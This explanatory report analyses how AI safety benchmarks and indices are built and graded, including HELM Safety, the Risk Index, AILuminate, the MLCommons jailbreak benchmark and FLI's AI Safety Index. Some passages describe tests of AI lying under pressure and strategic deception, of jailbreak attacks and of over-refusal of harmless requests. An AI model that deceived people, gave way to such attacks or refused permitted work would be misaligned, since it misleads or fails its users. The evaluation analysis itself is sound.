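| 4 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

With only P and Q on the leaderboard, Q wins three of the five tests and leads by a mean win rate of 0.60 to 0.40. Then R is added. R scores between P and Q on the first two tests, so P gains a win and Q a loss on each. On the other three tests, both beat R. P's mean win rate rises to 0.70 while Q's stays at 0.60, so P now leads even though neither one's test scores have changed. Their arithmetic means, 0.76 for P and 0.71 for Q, are the same with or without R.

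The reversal matters in practice because developers often release several versions of the same model. If these similar models score between two rivals on some tests and below both on the rest, they can affect which rival ranks first.

### What a weight really does

Suppose the publisher adds a second refusal test so similar to the first that A and B each get the same score on both. The four components still have equal weights, but refusing harmful requests now makes up half the total instead of a third. The arithmetic mean is now 0.763 for A and 0.725 for B. The geometric mean, which had favored B, now also favors A, by 0.739 to 0.720.

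Equal weights are therefore a judgement about which tests to include. A later section describes research that has measured how much safety benchmarks overlap. The OECD and the Joint Research Centre suggest checking correlations for double counting, but warn that a strong correlation does not prove it. Two components might correlate because they measure the same thing, in which case removing one loses no information. But they might also correlate because two different problems tend to occur together, and removing one would then lose information.

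A component's influence also depends on how much models differ on it. If every model scores 0.99 on a test, that test cannot affect the ranking, even with a weight of 90%. For an arithmetic mean *M*, the share of the variance between models that comes from component *k* is

$$\frac{w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_k, M)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)}$$

When the components are uncorrelated, each one's share of the index's variance is proportional to its squared weight times its own variance. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* describes an index that gives equal weight to several tests of political and social harms. One component's scores run from 68 to 100 and another's from 62 to 71. If their standard deviations are in the same proportion as those ranges and the two are uncorrelated, the wider one accounts for about 93% of the variance the pair contributes, whereas a reader would probably expect equal weighting to give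 it half.

A component with a wider spread of scores should have more influence on the total if models really do differ much more in that kind of harm. The extra influence is a fault when the spread comes from the difficulty of the items, because a builder can then give a component more influence just by replacing easy items with ones that about half the models pass.

The OECD and the Joint Research Centre describe several ways to set weights, including asking experts to divide 100 points among the components, surveying the public, and deriving weights from the data by methods such as principal component analysis, which finds the combination of components that varies most. Weights derived from the data in this way reflect how scores move together, not necessarily how serious the harms are. (The Epoch Capabilities Index, covered in a later section, estimates a scale from the data differently.)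 A publisher can also set different weights for different users. Artificial Analysis gives one knowledge test 35% of the weight in its engineering index and 15% in its general index.

*Sensitivity analysis* shows how much such choices matter. The builder recomputes the index many times while varying the components, the normalisation, the weights and the averaging rule, and records how far each ranking moves. For A and B, much of this can be done by hand. With weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ for the three components, in the order of the table, the difference between their arithmetic means is

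$$M_A - M_B = 0.15\,(w_1 - w_2)$$

Model A leads whenever the weight on refusing harmful requests ($w_1$) is greater than the weight on answering harmless ones ($w_2$). The weight on truthfulness doesn't affect which model leads. If all combinations of weights are equally likely, A leads in half of them. With the geometric mean, A leads only if $w_1$ is more than 1.4 times $w_2$, which happens in about 42% of combinations. A publisher who ran this check would have no good reason to rank either model above the other.

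Other rankings hold across a wide range of weights. *FORTRESS* (2025) pairs each expert-written harmful prompt about national security and public safety with a harmless one. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.09 for risk and 21.8 for over-refusal, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.29 and 1.4. Lower is better for both scores. In a weighted arithmetic mean of the two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro unless over-refusal gets more than about 72% of the weight.

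Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard ranks models by risk score and shows the over-refusal score next to it, rather than combining the two. Readers can therefore see how often a low-risk model also refuses harmless requests.

### The case for one number, and HELM Safety

Publishers of composite scores mostly argue that these scores are convenient and make models easier to compare. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a leaderboard, noted that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018 but that evaluations of leading models used only 12 of them. In its table of 24 prominent models and five benchmarks, developers or benchmark builders had reported a full, current result for only 17 of the 120 combinations. A developer could report the tests its model did well on, and nobody could compare that model with a rival whose developer reported different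 ones.

This is a strong argument for running the same tests on every model but a weaker one for averaging the scores, because a table with five columns would also allow comparisons. The average helps someone who has to shortlist a few models out of dozens without a particular use in mind.

HELM Safety uses five datasets:

- BBQ has 58,492 multiple-choice questions that test for social bias.
- SimpleSafetyTests has 100 requests that almost anyone would consider harmful.
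- HarmBench has 321 harmful prompts, chosen to test resistance to jailbreaks.
- Anthropic's red-team dataset has 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies out of a model.
- XSTest has 450 prompts, some harmful and some that only look harmful.

The headline score is the unweighted mean of the five results, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Pooling all the listed items instead would give BBQ about 59% of the weight and SimpleSafetyTests 0.1%. But when averaging by dataset, one SimpleSafetyTests prompt would count as much as 585 BBQ questions if every listed item were used.

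Three of the five datasets consist of harmful prompts or attacks, so HELM Safety resembles the example with the extra refusal test. Only XSTest checks whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. Of its 450 prompts, 250 are safe, so this check has about 11% of the total weight. Suppose a model refuses everything, and the judges give it full marks on harmful prompts and none on harmless ones. It would score zero on BBQ because it never picks an answer, but its headline score would still be about 0.69.

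The leaderboard has grown since 2024. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page uses release 1.17.0, which has results for 81 models. The page marks the HarmBench component as saturated.

### The Risk Index and the Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, publishes a Risk Index on which lower is safer. As described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, it is the mean of six tests on a scale from 0 to 100:

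$$\text{Risk} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} r_k$$

One test measures how well a model answers biology questions that could also help someone do harm, and another measures how easily attackers can jailbreak it. A third compares the model's stated confidence with its accuracy on hard academic questions. The other three measure lying under pressure, strategic deception in text-based scenarios, and harmful actions in text adventure games. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, 33.6, when the newsletter came out. Gemini 3 Pro came ninth, although it led the organisation's capability rankings.

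These tests cover much more varied behaviour than HELM Safety, which makes double counting less likely but the weights harder to defend. If a model becomes six points less overconfident about exam questions and six points easier to jailbreak, its Risk Index stays the same, even though one component is a gap between confidence and accuracy and the other reflects successful attacks. The jailbreak score itself is more useful to someone who worries mainly about misuse.

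Refusing more biology questions can lower a model's risk score, but no component of the Risk Index measures over-refusal, meaning how often the model also refuses harmless questions.

*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched in December 2026. The index uses five evaluations to produce a refusal rate on harmful requests and a compliance rate on harmless ones, then combines them in a mean that gives the refusal rate more weight. The company includes harmless requests because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. It gives refusals more weight because it limited the index to harms that almost everyone condemns, leaving out bias, manipulation and other areas where the right answer is a matter of judgement.

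If that mean is arithmetic, with weight *w* on the refusal rate *R* and the rest on the compliance rate *C*, the score is

$$wR + (1-w)C$$

A model that refuses everything scores *w*, or 0.67 if refusals count double. Under this formula, A beats B at any weight above one half. The ranking therefore depends on a value judgement, but the publisher states that judgement and gives a reason for it.

The index also compares models tested under different conditions. To imitate how a motivated attacker would use each model, Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers. The scores are therefore useful for judging what an attacker could get out of a model, but an open-weight model's score could be too low for a company that plans to run it behind its own filters.

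### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index measures capability rather than safety, but the company documents its construction in unusual detail. Version 5.0.1, current since November 2026, has nine evaluations in four categories, and each category has 25% of the weight.

| Category | Evaluation | Weight | Tasks | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
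| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | 91 | Elo rating, converted and clamped |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | Objectives completed; zero for a broken guardrail |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | Meeting every criterion |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | Tests and a rubric; zero for any failed blocking check |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | Passing the test suite |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 | Passing the test suite |
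| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 | A correct answer |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | 3,000 | Accuracy (10%) and avoiding false answers (5%) |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | A correct answer |

The total is a weighted arithmetic mean, and one of its components, AA-Briefcase, is itself a composite. AA-Briefcase consists of tasks from long office projects. Judges compare pairs of submissions for the quality of their analysis and presentation, and separately check each submission against a list of criteria. The company turns the results of these checks into simulated matches so that all three parts can enter one Elo rating. Once the rating is converted to a score and given its 15% weight, an advantage of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index, provided neither rating reaches the clamp.

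A single task can have a large effect on a model's index score. Each of the 40 CritPt physics problems is worth 0.25 index points, while the accuracy part of an AA-Omniscience question is worth about 0.003. Solving four more physics problems would put a model one point above another that otherwise scored the same.

Models with different strengths can also get the same total. On version 4.3, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53. Claude Fable 5.1 did better on AA-Briefcase and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, while GPT-6 Astra did better on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA. A company choosing between them for work in a terminal would learn more from their Terminal-Bench scores, 59.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 52.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, than from their equal totals.

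Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its index has limitations and may not apply directly to every use, but still considers it a more useful synthesis for comparing language models than any other metric. Testing the company's opinion of its own product would require choosing a specific use, such as predicting which model customers prefer after a month, and comparing how well this and other indices serve it.

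### Revisions break comparisons over time

As models improve, tests become saturated and publishers replace them. In June 2026, for instance, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench, a test of instruction following. Removing saturated tests keeps the index informative about current models, but it changes what a point on the index represents.

GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3, both of which were in use in September 2026. The scores differ because the index changed between versions. New and replacement tests made up 40% of the weight in version 4.3, and the publisher chose them partly because they were harder. An earlier revision had a larger effect. The leading models scored 50 on version 4.0, compared with 73 on the previous version, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*.

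Comparing scores across versions can make progress look like decline. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in June on version 4.1, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 53 in September on version 4.3. But Claude Fable 5 scored 50 on version 4.3, so the newer model was three points better.

Subtracting a constant from the older scores doesn't make them comparable with newer ones, because a revision can change models' scores by different amounts. Between versions 4.1 and 4.3, Claude Fable 5 fell by 10 points, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro, an open-weight model from Xiaomi, fell by 16, from 42 to 26. Revisions can also change the ranking, and both rankings may be correct for their own mix of tests. Claude Opus 5 led GPT-6 Astra by 63 to 61 on version 4.1.1 but trailed it by 51 to 53 on version 4.3.

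Artificial Analysis recalculates its published scores on the current version of its index, so models on its live leaderboard remain comparable with each other. Scores quoted in old news articles and company announcements are not updated, and a fixed score named in a contract or regulation wouldn't be either. A quoted score is therefore ambiguous unless the index version is given with it.

The revisions also accumulate quickly. By November 2026, eight of June's nine evaluations had been dropped from the index or replaced by harder or substantially different successors, and the ninth, AA-Omniscience, was in a new version. When goods leave the basket of a price index, statisticians usually price the old and new baskets at the same date and link the two series. An index publisher could similarly run a set of models on both versions and estimate how scores correspond, but the link would be approximate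 because the scores of Claude Fable 5 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell by different amounts.

### What the error margins include

In earlier versions of its methodology, Artificial Analysis estimated a 95% interval of less than ±1% for the Intelligence Index, based on more than ten repeated runs of certain models. Because the interval comes from repeated runs, it doesn't account for the choice of tasks, the judges' errors or the weights.

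The choice of tasks alone can matter more than repeated runs suggest. Treat the tasks in version 5.0.1 as random draws from larger pools, and take the worst case, in which a model scores 50% on every test. Leaving aside AA-Briefcase, whose Elo rating needs a different calculation, the standard error of component *k* is at most $\sqrt{0.25/n_k}$ for $n_k$ tasks. If errors on different tests are independent, the standard error of the total is

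$$100\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\,\frac{0.25}{n_k}} \approx 1.5 \text{ points}$$

A 95% interval would then be up to 3 points either way, mostly because the science and coding tests are small. The margin of error on the gap between two models is usually smaller than it would be if their scores were independent, because both attempt the same tasks and a set that happens to be hard lowers both scores. Still, a one-point lead on the index is weak evidence that the leading model would stay ahead on a new set of tasks.

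The effect of the models used as judges is harder to express as an interval. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that graded three of its tests and updated the tasks and grader of a fourth. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. The company had checked the new graders against human judgement and considered them more reliable, so Muse Spark 1.2's earlier score was probably too low by more than the published margin.

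## Grading against a reference system: AILuminate

AILuminate is a safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots from MLCommons, a non-profit group of companies and researchers. It grades each chatbot from Poor to Excellent. Every grade except Excellent depends on how the chatbot compares with small open-weight models, so a chatbot's grade can fall even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

### From prompts to violations

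Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe version 1.0. Its prompts cover twelve hazards in three groups:

- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Non-physical hazards: intellectual property, defamation, non-violent crimes, hate, and privacy.
- Contextual hazards, which matter only in some settings: sexual content, and specialised advice on elections, finance, health or law.

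Three suppliers wrote the prompts. Some are written as if by naive users who ask outright, and others as if by users who know a little about AI safety and offer a misleading excuse. MLCommons drew a practice set and an official set at random from the same pool, each with 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per hazard. Developers can test their systems on the practice set, but the official set, which determines the grade, stays hidden.

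The judge is an ensemble of language models that labels each response as violating or not violating a written standard. For example, a response may describe violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. Specialised advice without a disclaimer violates the standard, even if it is correct. MLCommons keeps the ensemble's models and the rule for combining their verdicts secret so that developers can't build the judge into their chatbots.

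To train the ensemble, MLCommons had three people label each response in a sample and took the majority verdict. It also adjusted each judge's threshold using entropy, a measure of how evenly the judge splits its probability between "safe" and "unsafe". MLCommons chose to keep missed violations low, and as a result the ensemble flags many safe responses.

### From violations to a grade

A system's score *S* is the percentage of its responses that the ensemble labels violating. Dividing it by the reference system's score gives the ratio that determines most grades:

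$$S^* = \frac{S}{S_{\text{ref}}}$$

| Grade | Rule | If the reference is at 2% | If the reference is at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | *S* at most 0.1% | at most 0.1% | at most 0.1% |
| Very Good | *S\** at most 0.5 | at most 1% | at most 0.5% |
| Good | *S\** between 0.5 and 1.5 | 1% to 3% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Fair | *S\** from 1.5 to below 3 | 3% to 6% | 1.5% to 3% |
| Poor | *S\** of 3 or more | 6% or more | 3% or more |

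The same rules produce an overall grade from all 12,000 responses and a separate grade for each hazard.

The reference comes from the two best-scoring "accessible" models, those with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). MLCommons uses the higher violation rate of the two, both overall and for each hazard, so the reference for hate may come from one model and the reference for privacy from the other. This rule guarantees that at least two accessible models earn an overall grade of Good or better.

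MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists version 1.0 grades for 15 English-language systems, mostly from 2024. None is Excellent, four are Very Good, eight are Good, two are Fair and one is Poor. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got Very Good, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got Good. Mistral Large got Fair on its own and Good with a filter on its output, so a buyer needs to check which configuration MLCommons tested.

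Using the worse of the two accessible models as the reference makes the grades noticeably more lenient. Google's Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model, is graded Very Good, which means its violation rate was at most half the reference's. If Gemma had been the reference, the other model would have had at least twice the reference's violation rate and dropped from Good to Fair or Poor.

These are old models, and the benchmark has since reached version 1.4. By May 2026, MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* counted 109 models tested across the AILuminate family, which also includes the jailbreak benchmark described below.

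### What a relative grade tells a buyer

Suppose a chatbot violates the standard on 300 of the 12,000 official prompts, a rate of 2.5%. If the reference rate is 2%, the chatbot's ratio is 1.25 and its grade is Good. Then better small models come out, and the reference rate for the next release falls to 1%. The chatbot still produces 300 violations, but its ratio is now 2.5 and its grade is Fair. Even if its developer had cut its violation rate to 1.6%, the grade would have fallen to Fair.

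Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve and raise the standard for everyone. Grading against a reference is useful to a buyer comparing products today, because a Fair grade means that small models anyone can download did better on the same test. The ratio also adjusts for the difficulty of the prompts. If MLCommons switched to prompts that doubled every system's violation rate, the ratios would stay the same, but a fixed limit of 2% would be much harder to meet.

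A school can't tell from a relative grade whether 2.5% is low enough for its pupils. In its FAQ, MLCommons calls Good the "minimum acceptable level of safety" given the state of the art. On its results page, it makes a weaker claim, that a good grade indicates risk as low as or lower than the reference's, not an absence of risk. The calculation supports only the weaker claim, because if the best small models became less safe, a chatbot could also become less safe and keep its Good grade.

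An absolute limit would answer the school's question better if the prompts and the judge stayed the same and someone could justify the limit. AILuminate sets one only for Excellent, and it can overlap with the relative grades. If the reference system's rate fell to 0.2%, the limit for Very Good would be half that, or 0.1%, so any system that qualified for Very Good would already be Excellent.

MLCommons ties each official score to a release and requires anyone who publishes a result to give the version number. Results from retired versions must carry a warning that they are obsolete. A buyer who cares about the absolute violation rate needs a contract that sets a maximum rate as well as a grade.

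Buyers also don't see a grade for every system. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades three systems and lists three more, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose providers had prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out the results.

### Errors near a cut-off

The chatbot with 300 violations has a ratio of 1.25 to a reference with 240. If the two results are treated as independent samples of 12,000 prompts, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.06 to 1.48, just inside the Good range. On a single hazard with 1,000 prompts, the same rates give 25 violations against 20, and the interval is about 0.7 to 2.2, which extends from Good into Fair. The true intervals are probably somewhat narrower because both systems answer the same prompts. Hazard grades are still much less certain than overall grades, and a second violation on a hazard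 this size is enough to lose an Excellent grade.

Ghosh and colleagues consider the evaluator's mistakes the largest source of error. They use its rates of missed violations and false alarms to calculate upper and lower bounds on each score, and they acknowledge that the resulting band can span several grades. They argue that these mistakes affect grades much less because the same evaluator also scores the reference.

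This is only partly right. If the evaluator misses the same share of violations in both systems, dividing one rate by the other cancels the error. False alarms don't cancel, because they add roughly the same amount to both rates and pull the ratio towards 1. Suppose the evaluator misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of safe responses.

| | True rate | Measured rate | True ratio and grade | Measured ratio and grade |
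|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.0% | 1.89% | 1.0, Good | 1.0, Good |
| Less safe system | 2.0% | 2.78% | 2.0, Fair | 1.47, Good |
| Safer system | 0.4% | 1.36% | 0.4, Very Good | 0.72, Good |

The evaluator treats all three systems alike, yet all three receive a grade of Good. Even a system that never violated the standard would have a measured violation rate of about 1% with this evaluator, ten times the limit for Excellent.

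### Unlike hazards in one rate

The overall score counts every violation equally. If they make no other mistakes, a system that leaves the disclaimer off 240 answers about law and money gets the same grade as one that gives usable help with indiscriminate weapons in 240 answers, because both have an overall violation rate of 2%. Each hazard has 1,000 prompts, so each makes up a twelfth of the test, regardless of how severe the harm is or how often people ask for it.

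The hazard grades would separate these two systems, but they are also relative to the reference, so the same grade can stand for very different violation rates. If the reference violates the standard on 0.5% of weapons prompts and 10% of advice prompts, a system would need a rate below 0.75% to be graded Good on weapons, but could be graded Good on advice with a rate of almost 15%.

The hazard labels are also approximate. MLCommons assigns each violation to the hazard of the prompt, so if a defamation prompt leads to a reply that helps with fraud, the reply counts against the defamation grade. The written standard allows users to leave out contextual hazards. A publisher of erotic fiction, for example, might want to leave out sexual content. But an official test has to include all twelve hazards, so the publisher's overall grade would count responses it wanted as violations.

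### What the prompts leave out

Each AILuminate test consists of one prompt and one response. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a chatbot starts giving unsafe responses over a long conversation, and it covers only hazards in the content of a single reply. MLCommons excludes bias, for example, because detecting it takes longer contexts or repeated interactions. The prompts are also artificial rather than recorded from real users.

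AILuminate doesn't measure over-refusal either. MLCommons accepts that a system could avoid violations while producing nothing useful, but believes such systems are outliers.

MLCommons says the tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal weaknesses, but a good result shows only that they didn't reveal a critical one.

### Ordinary and adversarial prompts

The original benchmark also leaves out expert attackers. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent eight open-weight systems the same harmful requests in plain and adversarial forms. The *resilience gap* is the fall in the share of non-violating responses:

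$$\text{RG} = \text{NVR}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

The test uses 24 requests for each of eleven hazards. It omits specialised advice because a violation there is usually just a missing disclaimer, and an attacker would ignore a disclaimer. The team ran the practice prompts on 12 systems and kept only the prompts that drew unsafe responses from at least two. It favoured those that most systems handled safely, and two reviewers made the final choice. This selection removes the easiest prompts, so the plain-request rates are not comparable with rates on the full safety benchmark.

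Violations made up 11.08% of responses to plain requests and 18.65% of responses under attack, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three systems with at most 31 billion parameters, which implies that it averaged close to zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger systems produced fewer violations under attack. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether these systems resisted the attacks, failed to understand the altered requests, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, or whether the evaluator misread their replies.

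The difference between small and large systems is also tentative. The team used one of the three small systems, Qwen 2.5 7B, to help choose the most effective attack settings, and a version of it helped generate one of the attacks, so its gap may be overstated.

The gap for text systems had been 19.8 points in version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reported that every model tested became less safe under attack. MLCommons changed the systems, requests, attacks and evaluator for version 1.0, so the smaller gap in that version isn't evidence of progress.

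| Hazard | Violations, plain requests | Violations, under attack | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The two hazards with the fewest violations on plain requests had the largest gaps, so a low rate in ordinary testing is weak evidence of resistance to attack. The plain-request rates are rough, however, because each hazard had only 192 responses (24 requests to each of eight systems), and a rate of 1.56% is three violations. That is too few to rank the hazards reliably, although the rise to 16.67% is probably too large to be chance.

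The evaluator for this test follows version 1.4 of the written standard, which scores each response from 0 to 2 on two scales. *Legitimization* is how far the response treats the harmful act as acceptable, and *enablement* is how much it helps someone carry it out. For nine of the eleven hazards, a 2 on either scale is a violation. For the other two, privacy and sexual content, only the enablement score counts.

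To check the evaluator, MLCommons collected human labels for 859 responses. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40, and one reviewer labelled the rest. Among the nine, reliability was 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.54 on legitimization and 0.63 on enablement. Compared with the human labels, the evaluator missed 16.4% of violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses.

Those error rates can't hold for the benchmark as a whole. An evaluator that flagged 37.9% of safe responses would report a violation rate of at least 37.9% for any set of responses, yet the measured rate under attack was 18.65%. The labelled responses probably included more hard cases than the full test, so the error rates can't be used to correct the published figures. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the violation rates as precise, but they consider the evaluator stable enough for relative grades. They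 also say its errors may vary between systems, which would make those grades less reliable.

The jailbreak benchmark uses the same five grades, but its reference is the second-best accessible system on plain requests. "Accessible" now means having up to 31 billion parameters. Only three systems qualified, so the middle one is the reference for all eight systems. MLCommons is withholding each system's results by hazard until it can publish them with margins of error.

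## Grading by expert panel: the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades the companies that develop chatbots, whereas AILuminate tests the chatbots themselves. Its Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, and seven outside experts give the grades. The indicators range from benchmark results to whistleblowing rules, so the index combines measures that have much less in common than AILuminate's twelve hazards.

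### From evidence to grades

The institute's staff first collect the evidence. For the Summer 2026 edition they used material available by 3 June, including system cards, company policies, research papers, interviews, benchmark results and news reports. They also emailed the companies a 35-question survey about matters that firms rarely publish, such as how they use models internally. They then sorted everything by company and indicator into grading sheets for the reviewers, one set per domain:

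- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing and rewards for finding flaws.
- Current Harms (9) covers safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy, safety incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4) covers a company's published policy for managing severe risks.
- Existential Safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
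- Governance and Accountability (4) covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10) covers published system prompts, voluntary commitments, incident reporting and lobbying on safety laws.

Reviewers grade whole domains rather than individual indicators, and each reviewer decides how much each indicator counts. The institute assigns reviewers to domains that match their expertise, so not every reviewer grades every domain.

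The grading sheets define each letter grade. In Risk Assessment, an A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations with independent review, and an F means there is no credible assessment. These are absolute standards, so a company's grade shouldn't depend on how its competitors did. But each definition combines several criteria. A C in Risk Assessment means partial assessments, little external input and serious harms that are "mostly controlled". A company with excellent tests and poorly controlled harms doesn't fit any of the definitions, so two reviewers who agree on the facts could grade it differently.

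The institute converts letters to numbers on the US grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. If $g_{dr}$ is reviewer *r*'s grade in domain *d*, and $n_d$ reviewers graded that domain, a company's overall score is

$$S = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6}\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{r=1}^{n_d} g_{dr}$$

The score then gets the highest letter whose value it reaches. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7.

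| Company | Score | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
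| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

### What the domain weights do

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) for Winter 2025, printed domain scores as numbers, so anyone can recompute the totals. Anthropic's was

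$$\frac{3.18+2.43+2.65+1.22+2.82+3.74}{6} = 2.67$$

The 1.22 is for Existential Safety. Without that domain, the average of the other five is 2.96, and Anthropic's grade rises from C+ to B-. The Summer 2026 report gives only letter grades for the domains, but Anthropic's D+ in Existential Safety means a score from 1.3 to just under 1.7. Dropping that domain would raise Anthropic's overall score from 2.66 to between 2.85 and 2.94, again a B-.

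The ranking is much less sensitive than the grades. Leaving the Existential Safety domain out of the Winter edition raises all eight companies' scores but doesn't change their order. A reader who thinks the domain is too speculative to grade therefore has reason to dispute the letter grades, but not the ranking.

The domains don't influence the ranking equally, because companies differ more on some than on others. In the Winter edition, Risk Assessment accounted for about 23% of the variance in overall scores, Existential Safety for 12% and Current Harms for 11%, although each had a weight of one sixth. Current Harms, the domain meant to cover outcomes rather than commitments or processes, had the least influence of the six.

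Within a domain, the number of indicators on a topic gives some idea of how much that topic counts. In the Summer edition, if a reviewer weighted all indicators in a domain equally, the three on whistleblowing would make up 12.5% of a company's overall score and the four sets of safety benchmarks would together make up 7.4%.

### Adding unlike things

An obvious objection to the total is that a refusal rate and a whistleblowing policy can't sensibly be added together. The total is easiest to defend as a formative index, but its weights then need justifying. Under equal weights, a company whose Current Harms grade falls from C to D can make up the loss by raising its Governance grade from D to C. The institute gives no reason in its methodology for treating these two changes as equal.

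The same fact can count both for and against a company. Releasing a model's weights counts against the company under Current Harms, because anyone can then remove the model's safeguards. In the Winter edition, the release could also count in the company's favour under Existential Safety, because outside researchers can study the model. Two reviewers objected that releasing the weights of the most capable models might do more harm than good.

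Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). It argued that its customers can build in the safety controls they need and that independent scrutiny of open models is a safeguard. The indicator on fine-tuning does disadvantage open models, but it can't explain Mistral's last place. If indicators within the domain count equally, raising Mistral's grade on this one from F to A would add only 0.07 to its score of 0.33. Mistral also has no published safety framework and didn't answer the survey.

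The same three companies lead all six domains, which might suggest that the index measures a single trait. The pattern could also reflect a halo effect, because reviewers know which company they are grading and a good impression in one domain can carry over to others. Companies that publish more also give reviewers more to reward in several domains.

### Benchmarks inside a domain

The benchmark results in Current Harms, which don't depend on reviewers' opinions of a company, come from HELM Safety, the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, AIR-Bench and TrustLLM. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests in 314 risk categories, which its builders drew from regulations and company policies. TrustLLM covers truthfulness, fairness, privacy and other aspects of trustworthiness. Higher scores are better on every suite except the Risk Index.

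| Company | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Risk Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Meta | not available | not available | not available | not available |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
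| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

Alibaba Cloud ranks first on HELM Safety, Z.ai on AIR-Bench, and Anthropic on the other two. Google DeepMind ranks third in the overall index but below xAI on the Risk Index. A panel that graded only these results would have ranked the companies differently.

Flaws in the benchmarks carry over into the evidence. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on BBQ, HELM Safety's multiple-choice test of social bias, probably because something went wrong with the run. Gemini's HELM average of 0.87 is correct only if it leaves out BBQ; with the zero included, it would be 0.70. Mistral's BBQ score of 0.14 is also below chance, but it counts in Mistral's average. Without it, that average would rise from 0.67 to 0.81, the same as Z.ai's.

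Gemini's AIR-Bench figures are also inconsistent. Its four category scores range from 0.81 to 0.85, but the grading sheet gives the average as 0.77, which is impossible if the categories cover the whole test. Alibaba Cloud's Risk Index average covers five tests instead of six because it has no result for the test on jailbreaks and other attacks. The other two Chinese companies did worse on that test than their average on the other five, so the missing result may improve Alibaba's average.

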